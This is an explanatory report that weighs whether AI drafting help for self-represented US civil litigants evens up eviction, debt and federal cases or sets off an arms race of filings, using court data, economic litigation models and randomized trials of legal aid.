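# Whether AI legal help for people without lawyers evens up cases or starts an arms race

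## People without lawyers, the help AI gives them, and the two predictions

In a civil case, one party asks a court to order another to pay money, leave a home, or do or stop doing something. In the United States, a person may bring or defend such a case without a lawyer, and in federal courts that right dates from 1789. People who do this are called self-represented or "pro se" litigants, and many of them face an opponent who has a lawyer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, self-represented litigants have had a cheap source of help that can explain legal terms, suggest claims and defences, and draft court papers.

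Some observers expect AI help to lead to evening up, where self-represented litigants get results closer to what the facts and the law support. Others expect escalation, where the parties or the court spend more on a dispute without getting a more accurate or faster result. An arms race is escalation in which each side files more because the other does.

### One case, from complaint to judgment

The ceiling of a Los Angeles tenant's home collapsed. He moved out and stopped paying rent, and his landlord sued. His story appears in Stanford Law School's *Justice for All*, an article on the school's work with the county's trial court.

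The plaintiff, the party who sues, starts a case by filing a complaint, which sets out what happened and what the court should order. In most state courts, the plaintiff only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about. Federal courts are stricter, as Shah and Levy explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). A plaintiff there must explain why a federal court may hear the case, name a legal theory, and state facts that make the claim plausible. The federal filing fee is $405, about double the median fee in state courts. Self-represented plaintiffs often fail at this first step, despite having a real grievance, because their complaints are weak. Judges must read these complaints generously and often overlook technical defects, but they cannot supply a fact that the plaintiff left out.

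The defendant, here the tenant, then has to file an answer. He missed the deadline, which was buried in the fine print. This is the most common failure by defendants, and it happens easily. David McClendon, a consultant quoted in The Journalist's Resource, points out that in many states defendants in debt cases cannot just turn up in court but must quickly file a formal written answer. Even a simple form can be too hard for them. New York lets debt defendants respond by ticking boxes, but one of the boxes concerns "laches", the defence that the plaintiff waited unreasonably long to sue. Court staff can rarely help. A Los Angeles clerk in the Stanford article regularly watches people struggle with forms and holds back, because the law bars her from giving legal advice.

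If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court to rule against them for that reason, which is called a default judgment. About a third of Los Angeles eviction cases ended this way in 2023, and several US jurisdictions report rates of 90 to 95 percent in debt cases. Plaintiffs are supposed to meet certain legal requirements first, but a student on the Stanford team found that those seeking default judgments quite commonly had not. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

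If the tenant had answered, the case would have moved on to motions, which are requests for a ruling before trial. A defendant may ask for dismissal, which means the judge ends the case without a trial, usually against the person who brought it. The parties may also have to exchange documents and other evidence, which is called discovery. Each motion, response and order is recorded as a docket entry and brings another deadline that someone could miss. Many disputes end in a settlement before trial, and a person without advice can do badly there too. Pew describes a widower, struggling with his late wife's medical bills, who unwittingly agreed to give the hospital $23,000 from the eventual sale of his house.

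### How many people, and on which side

State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year. The usual estimate, which appears in Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, is that at least one side has no lawyer in 75 percent of them. That figure is old and comes from a National Center for State Courts study of more than 900,000 cases from 2012 and 2013, which NCCRC's *3/4 of civil cases have one unrepresented party* (2015) summarises. In that study, the party without a lawyer was usually the defendant.

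Newer figures from one state show the same tilt. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed from July 2025 to June 2026, outside Denver's county court:

| Type of case | Filing parties without a lawyer | Responding parties without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| County civil (mostly debt, some eviction) | 17% | 96% |
| District civil (larger claims) | 16% | 61% |
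| Family | 76% | 74% |

These figures record one point in time, and some of the people counted will have hired a lawyer later. But the gap in the first row is far too wide for later hiring to explain, and figures from other places are similar. Fewer than 4 percent of debt defendants have a lawyer, according to Pew. For California, Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* puts the share of debt defendants without a lawyer at 95 to 99 percent. In Los Angeles evictions in 2023, nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants. Family cases are different, since most people on both sides have no lawyer and both sides can use the same chatbot.

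In federal courts, the typical self-represented litigant is the plaintiff. These courts are small by comparison, with 303,563 civil filings in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts. For two decades, about 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a self-represented party. That share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. Shah and Levy count 39,167 cases that year in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer and 3,896 in which only the defendant did.

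This split matters because federal courts keep a single national record of their cases and state courts do not. Much of the best data on AI and self-representation therefore describes people who chose to sue. Findings about them may not apply to tenants and debt defendants, who did not choose to be in court and often face a default judgment if they don't file even a poor answer.

### Four uses of AI

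Most public argument concerns general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The user supplies the facts, asks what to do, and often files the output. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The exact share is hard to determine. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that a single detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The known danger for users is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case or quotation that does not exist, which laypeople are poorly equipped to spot.

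Legal-help tools are narrower. Companies, legal aid bodies and courts build them for particular problems, such as answering a debt suit or clearing a criminal record. Sometimes a lawyer is in charge. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* describes a clinic in Tennessee where volunteer lawyers used AI to complete record-clearing paperwork in minutes instead of an hour, which left more time to talk to clients. When no lawyer is involved, licensing law limits how far the provider can apply the law to one person's facts.

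Courts can also run AI tools themselves, both to help the public and to do their own work. The Los Angeles court already has a chatbot for traffic cases, called Gina. With Stanford, it is developing another chatbot that refers people to legal help, and a checker that flags legal errors in requests for default judgments before the court grants them. The Stanford team took more than half an hour per case to review debt buyers' paperwork by hand. In preliminary evaluations cited by Pew, reviewers with AI support made 53 percent fewer errors and took 33 percent less time than those without it. Unlike a drafting tool, such a checker can protect a defendant who files nothing.

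Finally, the opponent may have a lawyer who uses AI research and drafting products built on legal databases, and who may pay a good deal for them. Bibas (2025), in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, acknowledges a divide between the powerful software available to top law firms and the free AI available to everyone else. General chatbots have improved a great deal since he wrote in March 2025, so the divide may have narrowed. In debt cases, though, plaintiffs could file cheaply long before chatbots, so if there is an arms race there, defendants did not start it. US debt suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013 as technology made it easy to buy old debts and sue on them in bulk. The pace has not slowed since. In the four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019.

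### Evening up or arms race

Stephanos Bibas, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, argues that AI could even up cases. Poor and even middle-class people often cannot pay a lawyer $200 an hour to fight an eviction, and decades of free help from the profession have not filled the gap. Bibas therefore compares AI with what these people have now, which is usually nothing, and thinks it is "probably already better than pro se litigants are". He also argues that much of a lawyer's value lies in handling complex, formal procedure, and that this value is less clear where procedure is informal. If he is right, a tool that gets the correct form in on time could provide a fair part of what a lawyer would. Bibas also wants simpler procedures, looser licensing and continued penalties for people who file without checking. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, sees "massive access-widening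 potential" in AI as well, but in Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) he favours tools in the courthouse over a private market.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give the fullest version of the arms-race prediction in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They separate outputs, such as motions and briefs, from outcomes, such as a debt cancelled or a home kept. AI makes outputs cheap, but a legal outcome often depends on whether one side's work is better than the other's, so if both sides improve, both do more work and neither gains an advantage. A party can also benefit from making the case expensive, since whoever faces the higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. They cite discovery as a precedent. Litigators used the growing mass of digital documents to burden each other, by requesting too much and handing over too much,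 even though digital search could have made documents cheaper to review. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is thin and that nobody can say how much of the rise digitisation caused.

Even without an arms race between the parties, judges would still have to read what they file. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warns that gains in access to justice may be lost in its delivery. Curl and colleagues cite his rough estimate that the volume of litigation will grow two- to fivefold. Their own claim is about what happens by default, and they expect reforms to the courts and the legal profession to change that.

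The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different cases. Bibas is thinking of a person with no help at all, while Curl and colleagues draw their best evidence from companies with lawyers on both sides. The Los Angeles tenant filed nothing, so he was not in an arms race. Curl and colleagues themselves say that more legal help would be valuable in debt cases, where over 70 percent of defendants lose by default even though many of the suits are meritless. In practice, the two camps differ over how the represented side will react once people like the tenant begin to answer. A debt collector might drop its weak suits and prove its sound ones, which would even up cases, or it might overwhelm the defendant with motions.

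### What would count as a fairer result

Research on AI legal help needs to measure whether results became more accurate, how much the opponent spent, and how much the court spent. The share of cases that self-represented litigants win does not show any of these. In a hypothetical example, a collector brings 100 debt suits. Eighty are sound, and 20 name the wrong person or the wrong amount. If nobody answers, the collector wins all 100, and 20 of the judgments are wrong. If AI helps the 20 people with good defences win, no judgment is wrong. If AI instead helps 20 people who do owe the money file so much paper that the collector gives up on them, 40 results are wrong, because the 20 faulty suits still succeed. Defendants win 20 percent of cases in both of the last two situations, so a study that reported only win rates could not be used to distinguish them.

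Accuracy is hard to measure because researchers seldom know what the right result was. One workable test is to check a claim against the documents the law requires. According to Pew, such research in California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests that courts may be entering judgments in debt cases that lack merit. How polished the papers look is a poor substitute for this test. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) distinguishes a complaint's formal polish from its legal effect, and getting into court from getting a remedy.

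It also matters why the opponent's costs rise. A debt collector who has to produce the original loan contract spends more than one who wins by default, but proving the claim was always the plaintiff's job. A landlord who is in the right but pays a lawyer to answer ten baseless motions has lost that money, since in the United States each side usually pays its own legal fees, whoever wins.

Shah and Levy treat each docket entry as a demand on the court's time. That time is scarce because only Congress can add federal judgeships, and hours spent on one case delay the others. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to framing self-represented litigants as a burden on courts. The objection has force because courts exist to hear valid claims, including those that people would otherwise have abandoned. The extra work counts as escalation only if it improves neither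 accuracy nor speed.

None of these measures captures the benefit of being heard. If the tenant had answered and lost, a judge would have listened to his account of the ceiling and told him why it did not excuse the rent. He might have found that easier to accept than a default judgment. Such a hearing is worth something even when the result is the same. But a person can file a paper without being heard. If a judge dismisses a long AI-drafted complaint without a hearing, the person who filed it may have gained little, while the opponent and the court have still spent time and money on it. The benefit should therefore be counted only where there is evidence that the person took part and that someone weighed what they had to say.

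## What models of litigation predict when drafting becomes cheap

When court papers become cheaper for one side to draft, how a landlord or debt collector on the other side responds depends partly on what each side stands to gain. Economists have modelled this since the early 1970s. Their models leave out a great deal, and most of the dollar figures below are only illustrative, but the models distinguish three changes that are easy to confuse in court statistics: more people suing, each side filing more per case, and one side becoming more likely to win.

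### The decision to file

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a person who has a legal problem worth v dollars if it is resolved successfully. The person can hire a lawyer, who costs pc and succeeds with probability πL. They can represent themselves, which takes drafting effort worth d dollars and succeeds with a lower probability, πS. Or they can do nothing. They choose the option with the highest expected payoff: πL × v − pc for hiring a lawyer, πS × v − d for representing themselves, or zero for doing nothing.

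Let v be the value of a claim, d the cost of drafting, pc the cost of a lawyer, and πS and πL the chances of success without and with a lawyer. Representing yourself is better than doing nothing when v is at least d/πS, and better than hiring a lawyer when v is at most (pc − d)/(πL − πS). Suppose drafting costs $1,500, a lawyer costs $10,000, and the chance of success is 10 percent without a lawyer and 40 percent with one. People then represent themselves when the claim is worth between $15,000 and $28,333. For smaller claims, the expected recovery is less than the cost of drafting, and for larger ones, the lawyer's better odds are worth the fee. If AI cuts the cost of drafting by 80 percent, to $300, the range widens to between $3,000 and $32,333.

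The extra claims between $3,000 and $15,000 come from new entrants, who would otherwise have done nothing, and those between $28,333 and $32,333 come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The lower range is three times as wide because the $1,200 saving is divided by 0.1 there and by 0.3 in the upper range. Most of the growth should therefore be new entry, unless claims of around $30,000 are much more common than small ones. Federal data also suggest this. Zhang and colleagues find no fall in represented filings or household legal spending, and Shah and Levy read the growth as mostly new entry.

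AI can save litigants money and still move results away from what the facts and the law support. A new entrant with a $10,000 claim goes from no chance of winning to a 10 percent chance, and is $700 better off on average because a tenth of $10,000 exceeds the $300 of effort. Someone with a $30,000 claim who drops their lawyer goes from a 40 percent chance of winning to 10 percent, and is also $700 better off on average because the saved fee outweighs the lower chance of winning. But if the $30,000 claim is sound, the right result has become less likely.

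Zhang and colleagues hold the chances of success fixed so that only the cost of drafting changes. If AI also raised the self-represented person's chance from 10 to 20 percent, the range would run from $1,500 to $48,500, with most of the further growth at the top. So a better tool would draw more people away from lawyers, including some whom a lawyer would have served better. Zhang and colleagues add that the effect is weaker where the papers are short forms. The tick-box answer in New York debt cases is one such form, and the hard part of completing it is understanding the boxes.

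The effort of drafting also deters people from filing weak claims. If drafting costs $1,500, a $15,000 claim is worth filing only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of success, but at $300 a 2 percent chance is enough. Cohen-Sasson therefore suggests that merit may matter less in the decision to file as drafting gets cheaper, and notes that this could happen even if nobody knowingly files a weak claim.

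The same thing has happened outside the courts. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects 50 examples, and the best measured comes from a Yale study of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site. Applicants who used AI got 51 percent more callbacks, but the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 51 percent, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead. Judges have no such substitute for reading the complaint.

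Still, the cost of drafting never screened claims well for merit. Someone with a 60 percent chance of recovering $2,000 would not have spent $1,500 on drafting, while someone with a 2 percent chance of recovering $100,000 would have. Cheaper drafting brings in small, sound claims as well as weak ones, and the filing model does not give the proportion of each.

A claim can be worthwhile for the person who files it but not for society as a whole. *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell 1981) points out that people deciding whether to sue count their own legal expenses and ignore the defendant's, which tends to produce too many suits. Suits can also benefit people outside the case. A landlord who knows that tenants can easily sue, for example, may repair a ceiling before it falls. Miceli (2008) attributes the social value of suits to this incentive to avoid causing harm,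 and concludes that there may be too many suits or too few.

### The contest once a case is filed

Suppose a tenant without a lawyer sues a landlord, who has one, for $10,000. The tenant files x pages and the landlord files y. The tenant's chance of winning is the tenant's share of the pages filed, x/(x + y). Each page costs the tenant s dollars and the landlord r dollars.

The tenant's expected gain is 10,000 × x/(x + y) − s × x. The tenant benefits from adding pages until the next page raises expected winnings by only as much as it costs, which happens when 10,000 × y/(x + y)² = s. The landlord's matching condition is 10,000 × x/(x + y)² = r. When both conditions hold, neither side can do better by changing only its own page count. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

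Dividing one condition by the other gives s × x = r × y, so the two sides spend the same amount, and the side with cheaper pages gets more of them. Adding the conditions gives a total of 10,000/(s + r) pages, which depends on the sum of the two costs. The tenant's chance of winning is r/(s + r), which depends on their ratio.

| Cost per page (tenant / landlord) | Tenant's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Pages the court reads |
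|---|---|---|---|
| $40 / $10 | 20% | $1,600 | 200 |
| $20 / $5 | 20% | $1,600 | 400 |
| $10 / $10 | 50% | $2,500 | 500 |
| $5 / $5 | 50% | $2,500 | 1,000 |
| $5 / $5, with a cap of 100 pages a side | 50% | $500 | 200 |

In the first row, the tenant writes slowly and the landlord's lawyer reuses old papers. In the third row, AI brings the tenant's cost down to the landlord's, and the odds become even. The landlord responds by filing 250 pages instead of 160 but cannot regain the old advantage. In this example, AI both evens up the case and starts an arms race in which both parties spend more.

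If AI instead halves both sides' costs, as in the second row, the tenant's odds and both sides' spending stay the same, but the court has twice as much to read. The same happens between the third row and the fourth. At two minutes a page, a judge would need under seven hours to read 200 pages and more than 33 hours to read 1,000.

A cap of 100 pages per side changes this. At $5 a page, each side would like to file 500 pages but stops at 100. The odds are still even, each side saves $2,000, and the court reads no more than it did at the start. The cap would help the tenant even without AI. At the original costs of $40 a page for the tenant and $10 for the landlord, the landlord would stop at 100 pages, the tenant would file about 58, and the tenant's chance of winning would rise from 20 to 37 percent.

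The table leaves out each side's cost of reading the other's papers. Suppose that is $5 a page. When drafting costs fall from $10 to $5 a page on both sides, each still spends $2,500 on drafting, but its reading bill doubles from $1,250 to $2,500. Cheaper drafting then makes both parties poorer, unless AI makes reading cheaper too.

### When judges weigh the merits

If page counts alone decide cases, improving tenants' odds does not make results more accurate. Suppose half of the tenants deserve to win. If every tenant has a 20 percent chance of winning, the right side wins in 20 percent of the cases where the tenant deserves to win and 80 percent of the cases where the tenant doesn't, so half of all results are right. If every tenant has a 50 percent chance, half of the results are still right.

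Katz's 1988 article *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* also accounts for the merits. In its model, each side spends money to produce arguments, and each further argument costs more to find than the last. The judge rules for the plaintiff if the plaintiff's arguments, plus a head start for the merits, outweigh the defendant's arguments and a random element. The head start is negative if the merits favor the defendant. The page-share rule is the special case in which the merits are even.

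The model can account for the merits by giving more weight to pages from the side in the right, for example by counting each as four of the other side's. A tenant's page then has a weight of 4 if the tenant is in the right and 1/4 if not. In equilibrium, the tenant's odds of winning are this weight multiplied by the landlord's cost per page and divided by the tenant's. If a page costs the tenant $40 and the landlord $10, a tenant in the right wins 50 percent of the time and one in the wrong about 6 percent. If their costs are equal, the figures are 80 and 20 percent.

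Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the tenants deserve to win. If half do, equal costs raise the share of correct results from 72 to 80 percent. If only one in five does, the share falls from 85 to 80 percent, because the tenants' earlier cost disadvantage mostly held back people who should have lost. The break-even point is about a third. Cheap drafting can equalize costs, but it makes results more accurate only if enough of the people it helps have a good case, and that proportion may well differ between tenants facing eviction and people filing federal civil rights suits.

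In Katz's model, a party whose costs fall always becomes more likely to win, but the opponent's reaction depends on which party that is. If the underdog's costs fall, the favourite does more work in reply, but not enough to cancel the underdog's gain. If the favourite's costs fall, the underdog does less work. So only the underdog's spending provokes more spending, although lawyers often say that all spending does. Self-represented litigants are usually the underdogs, so the model implies that their opponents will respond to their use of AI by doing more work, which offsets part of the gain.

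When costs fall for both sides, both do more work, and the side that can keep finding useful things to add gains the advantage. That may often be the represented party, whose lawyer can hire experts or demand documents after a layperson with a chatbot has run out of good points. Both sides also do more work in close cases than in lopsided ones, so making a case more even raises their spending. In the table, each side spends $1,600 when the odds are 20 to 80 and $2,500 when they are even.

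Having more at stake has the same effect as having lower costs. Katz takes this as support for the old observation that repeat players, such as companies that constantly sue or are sued, have an advantage over people who go to court once. A debt collector who worries that one defeat will encourage other debtors will fight harder than the debt alone would justify. But the same effect can favour a tenant, whose home may be worth more to them than the rent is to the landlord.

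In one version of the model, each side responds to any increase by the other with an increase of its own, so there is no equilibrium and the result would be a literal arms race. Katz sets this version aside because little can be worked out from it, but does not show that it never occurs.

A person's first filing matters most because each additional one helps less. Suppose a collector suing for $10,000 files ten pages and no more, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total pages. A defendant who files nothing loses. A one-page answer gives the defendant a 9 percent chance of winning, which saves $909 on average. An eleventh page saves another $238, and a forty-first saves another $39. AI that helps people answer a lawsuit at all should therefore change results much more than AI that helps them file a tenth motion, even if both take up the same amount of court time per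 page.

### Settlement and nuisance suits

Most cases settle, so the parties may never write most of these pages, but the cost of writing them still affects the settlement. If the odds are even and each side would spend $2,500, the tenant expects to net $2,500 from a trial and the landlord expects to lose $7,500. Both would do better to settle for any amount in between, which gives the tougher negotiator a wide range to exploit. The 100-page cap narrows that range to between $4,500 and $5,500.

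A plaintiff can profit from a case that would never be worth taking to trial. In an example from Rosenberg and Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985), filing costs the plaintiff $25 and a trial would cost another $100. The plaintiff has a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000, so the expected award is only $10 and both sides know the plaintiff would not go through with a trial. But the defendant loses the full $1,000 by default unless they spend $200 on a defense, so they do best to pay a demand for $180. The suit is profitable whenever filing costs less than defending and less than the sum claimed.

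The same leverage helps people with good claims. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost $250. Going to trial isn't worth it, yet the plaintiff can still get up to $200 in a settlement. Remedies for nuisance suits can therefore hurt plaintiffs like this one. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants block enforcement of any settlement, which would remove the reason to bring a nuisance suit. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replied that this would also shut out legitimate claims.

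Cheap drafting changes little here because filing was already cheap compared with defending. Cutting the cost of filing from $25 to $5 adds only $20 to the plaintiff's profit. Cheap drafting matters more for companies that face many similar suits. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 suits that share $20,000 of preparation and need another $50 each, so defending costs $70 a suit. If filing takes $100 of a plaintiff's money and time, nobody will sue just to get a $70 settlement, but the suits become worthwhile if AI cuts that cost to $20.

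AI could also make the defence more expensive. A defendant's one fairly cheap move is to ask for dismissal, but Rosenberg and Shavell note that a skilled drafter can write a complaint that survives this. The defendant must then gather evidence, which usually costs much more. If a chatbot gave self-represented plaintiffs that drafting skill, weak suits would have more nuisance value. But defendants can use AI too. If it cut the cost of a defence from $200 to $40, a nuisance plaintiff could get at most $40.

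In debt cases, the collector can file cheaply and wins if nobody answers. Suppose a collector sues for $2,000 on a debt it cannot prove, and a proper defence would cost $2,500. The defendant does better to pay or default, and the collector gets everything. If AI brings the cost of an adequate answer down to $100, the defendant should refuse any demand above $100. A collector who would not go to trial then has no reason to sue if filing costs more than $100. This is the best theoretical argument that AI help could even up cases without an arms race, because weak suits would disappear before the two sides began exchanging filings. The argument assumes that defendants know about the suit and realise it is weak.

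Making the loser pay both sides' costs, as courts generally do in Britain, would remove all nuisance suits from the model. A defendant who fights would get the $200 back, so would have no reason to settle. With the costs in Rosenberg and Shavell's first example, plaintiffs would also become more willing to go to trial if their chance of winning was above two-thirds, and less willing if it was below. Rosenberg and Shavell caution that they are not recommending the rule, because the total amount of litigation might rise. The rule also works badly for self-represented litigants, because it would not deter someone who can't pay the other side's costs but could frighten off someone with a fair claim and modest savings.

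### The arms-race argument and the replies to it

Curl and colleagues' arms-race argument matches what the contest model predicts when both sides' costs fall together. They also give two reasons why lawyers might do even more work than the model predicts. Many lawyers charge by the hour and so gain from longer cases, and their clients cannot easily judge, even afterwards, whether the extra work was useful. Katz assumes that lawyers spend only what serves the client, so the model leaves this out. A self-represented litigant does not have this problem, but an opponent's lawyer might answer an AI-drafted motion at greater length than the client needs.

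Curl and colleagues acknowledge that more work could also mean better work, but they doubt that the benefit outweighs the cost. One of their examples is the typical company merger agreement, which grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The legal scholar John Coates has defended the added length as a response to real new risks, while others note that German contracts seem to work well with fewer words. Curl and colleagues also say that their argument does not apply to tasks without an opponent, such as planning an estate, and that page limits or the simplicity of some areas of law may stop an arms race early.

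The main historical precedent cited for an arms race is discovery, where a trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) are more hopeful in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*. They expect software that sorts documents by relevance to lower the total cost of discovery and narrow the gap between what the two sides pay. That would weaken the case for strict rules on federal complaints, which courts adopted partly to protect defendants from plaintiffs who use the cost of discovery to force a settlement.

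Curl and colleagues reply that judges may allow broader requests once each document is cheaper to review, since federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the case. The contest model helps to show that the disagreement is about what judges limit. Cheaper review saves the parties money if a judge limits the number of documents, which works like the page cap, but if the judge limits only the bill, the volume can grow until the savings are gone.

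Engstrom and Gelbach are more worried about information. They predict that legal technology will widen the gap between what well-funded parties know and what everyone else knows, even as costs converge. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, by Engstrom and Engstrom, gives an example that predates ChatGPT. Car insurers price injury claims with a program called Colossus, which draws on confidential records of past settlements, and they reportedly settle for about 20 percent less than they did before adopting it. Large companies also use software to predict which cases they would win, so that they can fight those and settle the rest. Judges then see mostly weak claims, and their rulings may make the law less favourable to later plaintiffs.

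A general chatbot does little to close this gap. It can explain the law to someone injured in a crash and write a good letter to the insurer, but it has not seen what the insurer paid in thousands of similar cases. In the contest model's terms, AI might make drafting equally easy for both sides while the insurer still knows better what to write and how much to offer. Both works predate today's chatbots, but a chatbot that drafts well still has no access to confidential files.

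The most important reply to Curl and colleagues is that many self-represented litigants start with no help at all, so AI can help them more than it helps their opponents. Katz's results support this, since the favourite's reaction reduces the underdog's gain without eliminating it. But the reply holds only if AI cuts the self-represented person's costs by a larger percentage than the opponent's. If a tenant's cost per page falls from $40 to $10 while the landlord's falls from $10 to $2.50, the tenant still wins 20 percent of the time, and the court reads 800 pages instead of 200.

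Curl and colleagues treat the judge's time as a separate bottleneck, which none of the replies addresses. Even if AI made every other task free, someone would still have to decide each case, and they think that person should be human. Judges who face more filings can take longer, hand work to assistants or make it harder to sue. Hiring more judges would be expensive. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel's calculation that moving all US funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase the courts' capacity by at most 30 percent, when it would probably need to double.

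## What trials show about legal help from lawyers, self-help materials and AI

The models in the previous section predict that a litigant's first filing is worth more than any later one, and that opponents respond to help for the weaker side without cancelling its effect. Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't is a poor way to test these predictions, because lawyers choose stronger cases and people who find a lawyer are often more organised and determined than those who give up. Randomized trials avoid this problem by choosing at random who is offered help. The two groups then have similar cases on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the offer.

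Trials of legal help are rare. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of studies of lawyers in US civil cases and trusted only two, both randomized. They did the review because the results of their own first trial, on unemployment benefits, had surprised them.

### Four trials of help from lawyers

Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, studied 268 tenants who queued at Manhattan's housing court in 1993 and 1994 to answer suits over unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked that each tenant was poor, faced eviction and stood to benefit from help. A numbered envelope then determined whether the tenant was offered a free lawyer or returned to the same place in the queue. Most of the lawyers were corporate-firm volunteers with little experience of housing cases, so legal aid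 staff worked closely with them.

Judgments went against 32 percent of the tenants who were offered a volunteer's help and 52 percent of the others. Among tenants with the offer, 16 percent defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 28 percent of those without it. Tenants with the offer also received fewer eviction orders and more agreements that required repairs or a rent reduction. The three judges did not know which cases were in the study. They had a reputation for helping people without lawyers, so the volunteers might have made more difference in front of other judges. The court's records do not show which tenants moved out or whether landlords made the repairs.

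Two later trials in Massachusetts were part of a Boston Bar Association pilot. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports the one in a District Court, which hears many kinds of case. Lawyers call partial help "unbundled". All 129 tenants attended a class on eviction, where staff helped them fill in an answer and a request for the landlord's evidence. Random assignment then determined which tenants were also offered a legal aid lawyer for the whole case. Of the tenants offered a lawyer, 34 percent lost their homes, compared with 62 percent of the others. Those offered a lawyer also saved an average of 9.4 months' rent relative to what the landlord claimed, compared with 1.9 months for the others. Individual results varied enormously, so a few very large savings probably pulled up the 9.4-month average.

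*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), by the same three researchers, reports the other trial, which covered 184 households, most of them in a specialised Housing Court. Everyone first attended a similar class or met a legal aid lawyer. One group was then offered a lawyer for the whole case. The other could use a "lawyer for the day", who helped tenants negotiate in the hallway and in mediation but did not file motions or speak to the judge. Households in the first group received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and those in the second at most 1.7, but their results were almost identical, and about two-thirds of each group lost their homes. The trial was too small to detect modest benefits, and its data are consistent with a true difference of up to nine percentage points.

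Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial concerned unemployment benefits. In Massachusetts, a worker or employer who disputes the first decision on a claim can have a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge. Between 2008 and 2010, 207 claimants asked for help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students. Those offered help won 76 percent of the time and the others won 72 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the offer delayed the decision by about two weeks. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients had been wrongly refused benefits by the state and would eventually win, so the offer probably made many of them wait longer for their money.

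| Trial | Offered group | Comparison group | Cases | Main result (with offer / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan evictions | Volunteer lawyer | No help from the project | 268 | Judgment against tenant: 32% / 52% |
| District Court evictions | Class and forms, then a lawyer for the whole case | Class and forms only | 129 | Tenant lost home: 34% / 62% |
| Housing Court evictions | Class or meeting, then a lawyer for the whole case | Class or meeting, then a lawyer for the day | 184 | Household lost home: 67% / 66% |
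| Unemployment appeals | Student lawyer | Contact details of other legal services | 207 | Claimant won: 76% / 72% |

### An offer of help and its use

All the figures in the table are for people grouped by whether they got an offer, whether or not they used it. In Manhattan, only 56 percent of the offered group ended up with a lawyer, while 4 percent of the other group found one for themselves. The 20-point drop in judgments therefore came from a 52-point rise in representation. If the offer did nothing for tenants who never got a lawyer, a lawyer prevented a judgment for about 38 of every 100 tenants who had one because of the offer. That estimate may be too high, since some of the tenants without a lawyer may have had advice from the project. Seron and colleagues report judgments against 22 percent of tenants who had lawyers and 51 percent of those who did not, a gap of 29 points.

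Greiner and Pattanayak studied offers of a lawyer because a legal aid office controls only the offer, though they report that many readers of their drafts found this silly. Researchers cannot ethically force people to accept a lawyer or stop them from finding another one, and the people who accept are likely to differ from those who don't. In the Housing Court trial, Greiner and colleagues did not compare tenants who used the legal aid office's lawyer for the day with tenants who went on alone, though the office was sure the first group did better. They left out the comparison because the tenants who came back for more help may have been more motivated, better with forms or in the right. Court records on AI have the same problem. People who draft their complaints with a chatbot differ from people who don't, so the chatbot may not be the cause of a difference in their results.

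Free help can also go unused. Only about 56 percent of the comparison-group households whose cases reached court used the lawyer for the day, even though they had already telephoned for help and attended a class or meeting, and the desk was easy to see outside the courtroom. A free chatbot is easier to reach, but its effect on tenants as a group depends on how many of them ask it about their case, and how early.

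In Manhattan, take-up was low partly because the project first tried to sort tenants into those who needed a lawyer, those who needed a paralegal and those who needed only advice. Staff stopped sorting because they could not tell the cases apart. In the unemployment trial, students rated the strength of each case after a telephone interview, but the ratings did not make the estimates more precise. Any plan to send simple cases to software and hard ones to lawyers would face the same problem.

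### Why lawyers made a difference in some courts and not in others

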